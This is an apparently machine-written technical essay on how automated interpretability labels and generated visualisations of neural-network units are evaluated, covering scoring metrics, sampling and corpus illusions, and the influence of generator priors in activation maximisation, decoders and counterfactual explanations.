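Fuzzing and detection catch different errors. One feature's label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because a marked "is" clearly fits it. The label scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs occur in all sorts of passages and it doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Human ratings of 81 labels agreed best with fuzzing (a rank correlation of 0.69), then with simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

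### A label that fits every top example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 passages and a unit is active on 1,000 of them. In all 1,000, someone is keeping information from someone else. 200 of them are about surprise parties, and the others include passages about sealed court records, hidden fees, and a seller who conceals a fault in a car. The unit responds most strongly to surprise parties, so the top 20 passages are all about them. The labeller sees those 20 and labels the unit "surprise parties". The corpus has 250 passages about surprise parties, and the unit is inactive on 50 of them.

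Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the unit. Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the label:

precision = 200 / 250 = 0.80

recall = 200 / 1,000 = 0.20

The label fits every example the labeller saw but misses four fifths of the unit's activations. An auditor searching the labels for "concealment" would not find this unit.

The choice of test passages determines whether a score reveals the problem. A scorer that applies the label perfectly gets a balanced accuracy very close to 1 if the activating passages come from the top 20, but only ½(0.20 + 1.00) = 0.60 if they come from the whole range of activations.

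Random passages are also a poor test for labels that are too broad. Suppose the labeller had written "parties", and 10,200 passages fit that label, including the same 200 that activate the unit. Precision drops to 0.02, but balanced accuracy with top examples is still above 0.99 because only about 1% of the inactive passages mention a party.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about top-and-random scoring. A neuron might activate only on "2000" but have the label "years 2000 and 2001". If a share *n* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − *n*)⁵, or about 0.5% when *n* is 0.1%. In the other 99.5% of tests, the label can get a perfect score even though its precision is 0.5.

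### The choice of texts

The labeller's mistake about surprise parties is understandable if it treated its 20 top examples as a random sample of the 1,000 passages. The chance that all 20 passages in a random sample would be about surprise parties is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion, so such a sample would be strong evidence against the correct label.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose label changed with the examples given to the labeller. When given the top examples, the labeller described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When given examples from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

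Wider sampling can also produce a worse label, however. Another feature responds most strongly to descriptions of food, often leftovers, and a label to that effect scored 0.89 on both tests. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the labeller wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, which scored close to chance. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the range as typical practice, so the examples given to labellers now often include weaker activations. The passages may still be too short. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens and expected poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text.

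The choice of corpus also affects the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and reported historical events, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each dataset alone would have supported a different, confident label.

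Two annotators then examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the random-direction sets, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

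Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's representation space, where sentences with similar meanings are close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and have something in common, even if the direction doesn't encode a concept. The annotators were people, so the illusion doesn't depend on a language model writing the label.

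According to *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), the risk is smaller for neurons that promote one particular next token, and for a corpus as mixed as the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets. Even then, a neuron may reach its highest activations in only one kind of text, so the same illusion could occur. The practical safeguard is to test a label on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

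### Familiar concepts and units without a name

When several labels fit the examples, the labeller's prior decides between them. In symbols,

*p*(label | texts) ∝ *p*(texts | label) × *p*(label)

where *p*(label) is high for ideas that people often write about. Instructions to the labeller can strengthen this preference. The prompt that Paulo and colleagues used asks for a short, concise description, forbids lists of possible interpretations and tells the model that it need not mention uninformative examples. A unit that responds to two unrelated things then tends to get either a label for one of them or a phrase vague enough to cover both.

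OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron may represent a concept that people do not understand or have no word for. It is hard to measure how often a labeller replaces such a concept with a familiar one, because researchers need units whose meaning they already know. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method that recovered the right description for 88% of artificial units, and for about 67% when the researchers restricted its texts or added noise. The researchers had built those units from short phrases written for people, so the test shows that a labeller can find familiar concepts but cannot measure how it labels unfamiliar ones.

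Natural language also leaves unclear exactly what a label covers. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) adopts a structured one. An auditor would have to learn to read such labels, which makes them less convenient than English.

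Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it are hard to summarise because they include any context where such words are likely to come next. Like the "John" neuron in the opening section, this feature needs a label that describes its effect on the output.

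### Error rates and causal tests

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best labels from Bills and colleagues, drawn at random from the 1,700 or so that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit it, and they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron. They counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was positive. The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. A neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on Wednesday in one sentence but not on Thursday in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

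F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired labels with random neurons. So the labels contain real information, but they are wrong too often for an auditor to rely on one without checking it. The original score did not help identify the better labels in this group, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and the score may separate good labels from bad ones better over its full range.

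Precision and recall show when a unit is active, but not whether the model uses it. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran the model on this prompt but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

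They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They then swapped groups of neurons chosen by the label and its score. On most tasks, these groups did about as well as random groups of the same size, with numbers as the only exception. Part of the failure came from testing single neurons, since a concept can be spread over hundreds of them. But the labels were also a poor guide to the relevant neurons, because groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the concept did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

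### High scores on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the pipeline on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. One kind of copy kept the trained table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while the others had random numbers there too. They trained autoencoders on each network, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and then did the fuzzing test.

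In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Random copies of the smallest models scored lower. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a token received a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores were close to chance.

Features in the control, a random network, may get correct labels because the network still starts from the same numbers each time it reads a given word. A feature can therefore respond consistently to the word "cat", which makes the label "the word cat" correct even though the network has learned nothing about cats.

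To check how simple the features were, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each one's activation over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

Here *q* is one token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In the random copies, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

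A high average score is therefore no evidence that the features reflect anything the target model learned. The labels can still be accurate, since even a random network's features can be labeled accurately. The entropies also suggest that trained and random networks have different features, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than these scores show. An auditor who wants to use an average score as evidence of learning should first compare it with the score for a random copy of the same model.

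### Testing labels on generated images

In vision models, a labeller can test a proposed label on new images. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built in 2024 around GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. MAIA can retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate new ones with Stable Diffusion, and edit an image to change one detail. It measures the neuron's response each time and then plans another experiment. If a neuron responds to images of dogs on grass, MAIA can generate one image of a dog on sand and another of grass with no dog.

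MAIA's developers compared its labels with labels from people and from an older method, MILAN. GPT-4 wrote 14 image prompts for each label, seven that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least from all 42 written for that neuron. If a label is good, the neuron's activation should differ greatly between the two sets. In a separate test on artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by people.

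CoSy (Kopf et al., 2024) uses generated images only for scoring. It compares a neuron's activations on images generated from the label with those on other images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows the weakness of such comparisons. Its example is a neuron that activates on pets, with six images, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

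| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose 1,000 images include 20 dogs and 10 cats, with no other pets, and a neuron's activation is 1 on these 30 images and 0 elsewhere. The labels "pet" and "animal" have the same recall, because both fit every image that activates the neuron, and "dog" has the same precision as "pet", because all the dogs and cats activate it. One of CoSy's measures, the average activation on images that fit the label minus the average on those that do not, barely separates "pet" from "dog". It is 1 for "pet" and 1 − 10/980, or 0.99, for "dog", although "dog" does not fit a third of the images that activate the neuron.

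Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks and applied them to 18 measures. One check removes half of the images counted as fitting a correct label, and the other adds images that do not fit. The score should fall in both cases. Only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both checks, and correlation failed when calculated on top-and-random samples.

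The image generator can also introduce errors. It may well add balloons when prompted with "birthday party". If the neuron detects balloons, the pictures will activate it, and the label "birthday party" will pass even though it is wrong.

### Errors shared by labeller and scorer

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the labels and to simulate the neurons. The score depends on how well the simulated activations match the real ones, which limits the errors this can introduce. Errors can still pass when the labeller and the simulator share an assumption. For example, both may read a vague phrase in the same way when an auditor would read it differently, or both may assume that a birthday party has balloons. Bills and colleagues checked for labels that only a model could decode, and found that people also preferred the labels with higher scores.

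A made-up example shows how much it can matter if the scorer shares the labeller's mistakes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the scorer passes 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 660 labels pass, and fewer than 5% of them are wrong. Now suppose the scorer shares the labeller's mistake in half of the 300 cases and passes all 150 of those labels, while still passing 10% of the other wrong ones. Then 795 labels pass, and about 21% of them are wrong.

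The design of the test can also raise scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia. The software used for these runs marks only the strongly active tokens in activating passages, but a larger, fixed number of tokens in other passages. For GPT-2 small, the averages were 1.9 and 3.6 marks. Given the fixed number, a rule that counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using any label, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

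Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and for the one scorer tested, removing the cue did not change the score. So the labels may well account for those scores, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this. In a fairer test on ordinary passages with no such cues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The labels evidently carried information, though the correlation was modest.

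Scores also vary with choices that have nothing to do with the unit. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed the corpus, the random draw of examples, the labeller and the wording of the labels. They measured how well a score holds up under such changes as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

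Reliability is 1 if every feature keeps its score. When paraphrasing was the only change to the labels, detection had a reliability of 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.93 for the larger Apertus-8B, while fuzzing had only 0.24 and 0.27. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, so a test can agree with people on average and still be unreliable for a single feature.

When the examples were redrawn at random, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict, or less, though the average scores stayed fairly stable. An auditor who picks the features with the best labels should repeat the scoring on several draws before trusting the ranking.

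### Rival labels and labelling agents

Harder test cases would help with many of these problems. OpenAI reports that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the results. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing each label on passages that don't activate its feature but do activate features with similar directions, so that the label has to distinguish between them.

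Recent agents automate this kind of testing. *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several explanations for each feature, because a single pass tends to miss features that respond to more than one pattern. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also keeps rival labels. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched ones that should not, and runs them through the target model. It then scores the label on seven measures and revises it, typically for up to five rounds.

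Rival labels are essential when a label is too narrow. In the surprise party example, 12 texts about surprise parties and 12 about ordinary parties would mostly confirm the label. The agent would find the error only if it also considered a label such as "someone is hiding something" and tried a text about a car with a concealed fault.

### Labels for what a unit does

For units like the reputation feature, the label can describe the unit's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues score such labels by having the target model write one text normally and another with the feature changed. A second language model then rates how probable the label *z* is after each text:

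intervention score = average of [log *p*(*z* | text with the change) − log *p*(*z* | normal text)]

A positive score means the change made the label more predictable from the text. The researchers must compare changes of equal strength, because a very strong one can make the model's output repetitive and trivial to describe. In Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. So some features that look meaningless from their inputs have a describable effect.

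Bills and colleagues had already proposed a causal test for labels based on inputs. Atkinson and Feucht explain that it replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the target model's predictions move:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

The ablation score has the same form as the fraction of variance explained, but it measures error by its effect on the model's output. Because it takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

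*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) includes a causal test in a task closer to an auditor's work. An agent receives a description of a concept and has to find the matching feature in a dictionary. It can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and see which features they activate. The evaluator then tests the agent's final choice on separate texts and by steering the target model with the feature.

Researchers often evaluate such agents by checking whether they can reproduce what human experts found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete, and that the agent's underlying language model may have memorised or guessed the published answer. The paper proposes an additional measure that requires no expert explanation and is based on whether components of the target model are interchangeable.

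## Image generators used to show what a network represents

An auditor of a vision model can look at a picture of what a unit responds to instead of reading a label for it. One way to make such a picture is activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation. This method searches for the image *x* with the highest value of

*s*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)

where *s*(*x*) is the unit's activation on the image, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the search step without a penalty:

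*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*s*/∂*x*

The derivative measures how a small change to each pixel would change the activation, and *η* sets the step size. Repeating the step many times can turn random noise into an image that strongly activates the unit. The penalty acts as a prior because it favours some images regardless of what the unit responds to.

### From noise to near-photographs

Without a penalty, the search rarely produces anything recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show an image produced by maximising the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, and call it "rubbish". *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes such images as full of noise and fine patterns that the network responds to strongly. These patterns don't occur in ordinary photographs, so they tell an auditor little about how the network behaves in use.

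Around 2015, researchers began adding hand-made penalties and constraints. Some penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at each step. Others shifted or rotated it slightly, which left only patterns that survived the movement. These methods reduced the noise, but blurring also suppresses real edges, so an auditor could conclude that a unit responds to soft shapes when it responds to sharp ones.

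Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a learned prior instead. It came from a method based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues took a finished generator *G* and searched for the code *y* with the highest value of

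*s*(*G*(*y*)) − *λ*‖*y*‖

The search changes only the code, so it can find only images the generator can produce. The results looked almost like photographs, a large advance at the time. But *Feature Visualization* warned that with a learned prior, it may be unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior.

When a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the grass contributed to the response. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesised for the neuron contains grass, the neuron is more likely to have learned to use grass. But the generator also learned from photographs, so it may draw grass around lawn mowers whether or not the neuron responds to grass.

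One test of how much the prior contributed used three new classifiers, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered images had rearranged quarters for the first classifier, swapped colour channels for the second and blur for the third. With the same generator, the search produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details for the neurons trained on the corresponding altered images. The layout, colours and sharpness of the generated images therefore did not come only from the prior. The test did not cover objects that usually appear together, such as lawn mowers and grass. An auditor can check those with edited images, as MAIA does.

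The generator also drew human and animal faces badly, and its pictures got worse as the target model's architecture differed more from CaffeNet's. A poor picture may therefore reflect the generator's limits. A clear picture doesn't guarantee that the neuron was strongly active, either. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly a neuron was active and how recognisable its picture was.

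### Diffusion models as the prior

Recent tools mostly replace the GAN with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a push towards higher activation at each step. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw each image *x* with probability

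*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the diffusion model's own probability of drawing the image and *β* is the strength of the push. The formula makes the prior's influence easy to calculate. In this made-up example, a unit responds to horses, but it responds even more strongly to a photographer's copyright stamp.

| Kind of image | Prior *p* | Activation *s* | Share of pictures, *β* = 1 | Share of pictures, *β* = 3 |
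|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.1 | 4 | 85% | 71% |
| Copyright stamp | 0.0001 | 6 | 0.6% | 29% |
| Anything else | 0.8999 | 0 | 14% | under 0.01% |

With a weak push, fewer than one picture in 100 shows a stamp, and an auditor would conclude that the unit detects horses. A stronger push makes the stamp appear. But if the generator never produces stamps, *p* is zero and no value of *β* will reveal them.

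Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 transcoder features from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They compared it with MACO, which optimises pixels directly, and with DiffExplainer, which optimises a prompt for a diffusion model. All three reached similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made it. EnergyDPS averaged about 2.9 and the other two about 2. These ratings show that the EnergyDPS pictures were easier to interpret, but not whether people saw the concept the feature responds to.

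In another experiment, the researchers pushed one feature's pictures towards a written description of a great white shark. Across four pictures, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while a score for matching the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly. Very different images can evidently activate the same feature about equally, so something other than the feature must determine which one the auditor sees.

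The auditor's conclusion also depends on how strongly the pictures activate the feature. For one feature, moderately activating pictures showed green surfaces with lines like a tennis court's, while the most strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball. An auditor who saw only the strongest pictures would describe the feature too narrowly, as a labeller does when it sees only the top examples.

A prompt-based method is also limited to what a prompt can express. In Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues' *DEXTER* (2025), a language model fills in the blanks of a prompt and a diffusion model generates images from it. DEXTER adjusts the language model's input to raise the target classifier's score. Another model then uses captions of the successful images to write a report on the classifier's biases. The auditor reads this report, and each step that produces it can introduce errors. DEXTER mainly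 targets a classifier's output classes, which usually have names. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on one DINOv3 feature, its best image reached an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

The network being studied can also be a diffusion model. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) searches for images that activate a feature inside one, starting from an image made by steering the model with that feature. The starting image may leave traces in the final one, so an auditor should compare the two before attributing every detail to the search.

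### Sampling a decoder many times

Activation maximisation usually shows one unit at a time. A decoder instead tries to rebuild an image from the network's full activation at one layer, which papers on vision models call a representation. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built such a decoder from a diffusion model. In training, it received a photograph with added noise *ε*, along with the target network's representation *r* of the clean photograph, and learned to predict the noise:

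loss = ‖*h*(*x* + *ε*, *r*) − *ε*‖

The trained decoder generates an image from a representation and random noise, so different noise gives a different image. Bordes and colleagues generate several images from the same representation and compare them. They argue that the representation contains the details that stay the same across the images and not those that vary. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) adopted the same rule.

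One study used an image generator to examine networks that learn from unlabelled photographs. Training encourages such a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, such as a greyscale copy. Images decoded from the backbone, the main part of the network, kept the pose and size of the animal in the original photograph, although many researchers had believed that the learned representations ignored these alterations. Images decoded from the projector, a small network that sits on top of the backbone during training, varied much more. Consistent with this, linear probes classified images about 10 percentage points more accurately from the backbone than from the projector.

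Attributing to the representation whatever all the samples share fails when the generator almost always adds the same detail. Suppose the target network encodes "cow" and ignores the background, and 98% of the cows in the generator's training photographs stand on grass. If the generator reproduces this frequency, the chance that all of seven independent samples show grass is 0.98⁷, or about 87%. The auditor would probably conclude that the representation encodes grass, even though the grass came from the generator's prior.

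Generating more samples would help only slowly. A better test is to give the target network a photograph of a cow on a beach and decode that representation. If the decoded images still show grass, the grass came from the decoder. Bordes and colleagues similarly changed a photograph's scale or colours and checked whether the decoded images changed too. When they made the photograph greyscale, the images decoded from the backbone also lost their colour, but those decoded from the projector did not. This difference is stronger evidence than constancy alone.

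They also fed the generated images back into the target network. For four networks trained without labels, the new representation was almost always closer to that of the original photograph than to that of any other. This check can catch an invented detail that the network encodes, but not the grass in the cow example, because a network that ignores the background gives the same representation with or without it.

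A detail that varies across the generated images may still be in the representation if the decoder has not learned to use it. Bordes and colleagues' decoder compresses each representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before using it, which could lose information. If a linear probe can recover the detail from the full representation, the auditor knows that the decoder missed it.

Decoders are also useful for comparing networks. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, two families of image encoders that differ only in their training objective. They found that encoders trained on image-based tasks kept significantly more image information. If the decoders have the same design and training, the prior affects such a comparison less than it affects a single picture, because a detail that every decoder adds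 cannot explain a difference between encoders.

### Objects that a generator leaves out

The copyright stamp in the earlier example was invisible because the generator almost never drew it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, measured such omissions in GANs that draw churches and bedrooms. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images to one of 336 object classes, then compared the average area each class covered. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed only slightly, so large differences between generated and real images probably came from the generator rather than from sampling.

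| Generator | Objects it drew too rarely |
|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, churches | People, cars, fences |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several types of furniture |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| StyleGAN, bedrooms | Doors, wardrobes, people |

StyleGAN, the newest of the three designs, matched the real images best overall, but it still had gaps.

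Averages don't show what happens in a single image, so Bau and colleagues also took real photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest image the generator could produce to each one. Searching the whole generator was too difficult, so they searched the inputs to its later layers. Those layers can draw everything the full generator can and possibly more, so if they cannot draw an object, neither can the full generator. In the reconstructions, large human figures and the parallel lines of fences were gone, and the rest of the scene looked normal.

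An auditor could not detect such a blind spot from the images alone. If a church classifier relied partly on people standing outside, pictures from this GAN might show only the building. Training can encourage such omissions. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains that the training objective, on one common account, penalises implausible images heavily but missing kinds of images only mildly. A generator can then do well by drawing a few kinds of scene convincingly.

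These GANs are old, and their omissions are weak evidence of what current diffusion models omit. But a diffusion model can still have a narrow prior. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their general image prior with one trained only on faces, one measure of picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed. They also acknowledge that even a broad natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that affect the target model. Comparing generated and real images, as Bau and colleagues did, would give an auditor a list of omitted objects to test separately.

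### Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

Neuroscientists have tested more directly whether pictures come from the signal or from the generator. Their studies use a brain in place of the target model. A person looks at a photograph while a scanner measures activity in small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A translator, often a linear regression, then converts the measurements into features that an image generator can use.

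Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two methods that used diffusion models to produce realistic pictures. Both methods used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans, and features including those of CLIP, a model that links images with text.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each voxel's values across the test images, generate five pictures for each and keep the best match (one method) | Convincing pictures from data with no information about the photographs |
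| Use a dataset whose training and test images share no categories | Realistic but wrong pictures, even for simple geometric shapes |
| Compare the predicted CLIP features with those of the correct image and 8,859 training images | The correct image was the closest match almost 0% of the time |
| Remove a group of similar images, such as skiing scenes, from the training data | The predictions moved to other groups, and often none fell in the correct one |
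| Give the generator the photograph's true features instead of predicted ones | The right kind of subject, but not a close visual match |

The original dataset made the methods look better than they were. Its images fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test images closely resembled training images. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly sorted the brain activity into familiar categories and the diffusion model invented the rest. An older method without a diffusion model gave recognisable reconstructions on both datasets, so the scans contained more visual information than the newer methods used.

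The regression explains part of the failure. Its prediction for a new scan is a weighted sum of the features *y*ᵢ of the training images:

*ŷ* = Σ *m*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

The scan determines only the weights *m*ᵢ. If the training images cover few kinds of content, the predictions stay within the space those images span. A geometric cross then comes out as a mixture of familiar scenes, which the diffusion model turns into a realistic picture. Shirakawa and colleagues call this problem output dimension collapse. In their simulations, more varied training data improved predictions for new content.

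Choosing the best of several pictures increases the number of matches that occur by chance. If a generator's output were independent of the signal and showed each of 40 categories equally often, the right category would appear at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. Over 1,000 test images, that would give about 120 apparent successes to display.

Realism is therefore very weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with assumed numbers. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do too, a realistic picture is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely when the reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to identify the right image among 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, success is 90 times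 as likely when the reconstruction is genuine. The candidates have to be similar to one another, or a reconstruction could succeed by matching only the right image's category. The measure used to compare the reconstruction with the candidates also has to be independent of the generator. In one reanalysis the paper describes, pictures built from CLIP features scored about 75% on a two-way choice when compared by CLIP features, where chance is 50%, but were close to chance when compared by pixels.

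The risk grows when the signal is weaker, as it is when people only imagine a picture. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) report in *Seeing Without Seeing* that five decoders were 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points less accurate on imagined pictures than on seen ones. They explain that when the signal is uninformative, the output becomes a typical image of its category. They propose measuring how much the output depends on the signal within a single category, but have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

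An auditor of an AI system has an easier task than a neuroscientist, because a network's activations are free of scanner noise and easy to collect in large numbers, but the same controls apply. To test a picture decoded from the representation of a particular church, the auditor can decode the representations of other churches and compare all the results with the original photograph. If the first picture is no closer to the photograph than the others, the decoder has recovered only the category.

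## Generated counterfactual images used to explain a classifier

Auditors use counterfactual images to explain why a classifier gave a particular image its label, which is a narrower question than the one in the previous section. A generator takes the image *x* and produces a similar image *x*′ that the classifier *f* labels differently. The auditor compares the two and treats the difference as the reason for the decision. If the classifier labels a mole as melanoma but labels a paler version as benign, the auditor concludes that the dark colour mattered.

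Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, give the standard formulation, in which *x*′ minimises

*λ*_c *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*′) + *λ*_d *d*(*x*′, *x*)

Here *y*′ is the label the auditor asks for, *L* is the penalty for missing it, *d* is the distance between the two images, and the *λ*s set the weight of each term. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, add that *x*′ should look like a natural image, which is why these methods need a generator. The formula doesn't limit the difference between the images to one attribute, or to attributes a person can see.

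### Training a GAN for one classifier

Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration (Singla and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator *G* that takes an image *x* and a requested classifier output *α*, such as 0.9 for a 90% probability of melanoma, and returns an altered image *G*(*x*, *α*). *DISSECT* (2021) describes the loss, which has three main parts.

| Part of the loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
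| −*D*(*G*(*x*, *α*), *α*) | Images that the discriminator *D* can tell apart from real images with the requested output |
| KL(*α* ‖ *f*(*G*(*x*, *α*))) | A classifier output that differs from the requested one |
| ‖*x* − *G*(*x*, *f*(*x*))‖₁ | Any change when the requested output is the one *x* already receives |

For a classifier with two labels, the middle part is *α* ln(*α*/*f*) + (1 − *α*) ln((1 − *α*)/(1 − *f*)). If the auditor requests 0.9, the penalty is about 0.79 when the classifier gives the altered image 0.3, and about 0.04 when it gives 0.8. After training, the auditor raises *α* in steps and gets a series of images that the classifier rates as more and more malignant. The loss does not specify which attributes should change.

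A generator that has never encountered the classifier may not draw what the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) addresses this with StylEx, which includes the classifier *C* in the generator's training. An encoder compresses each image into a code. The generator combines the code with the classifier's output for that image, converts both into a long list of "style coordinates", and rebuilds the image from them. The loss is

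loss = *L*_adv + *L*_reg + *L*_rec + *L*_cls

The first term rewards realistic images, the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and the third penalises differences between the image and its copy. The fourth, *L*_cls = KL(*C*(*x*′) ‖ *C*(*x*)), penalises a copy *x*′ that the classifier scores differently from the original *x*.

A search then changes one style coordinate at a time across many images. It keeps the coordinate that moves the classifier's score most on average, sets aside the images explained by that coordinate, and repeats. The auditor gets a short list of edits, such as wider pupils or a more open mouth for a cat-and-dog classifier. The table shows how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision.

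| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |

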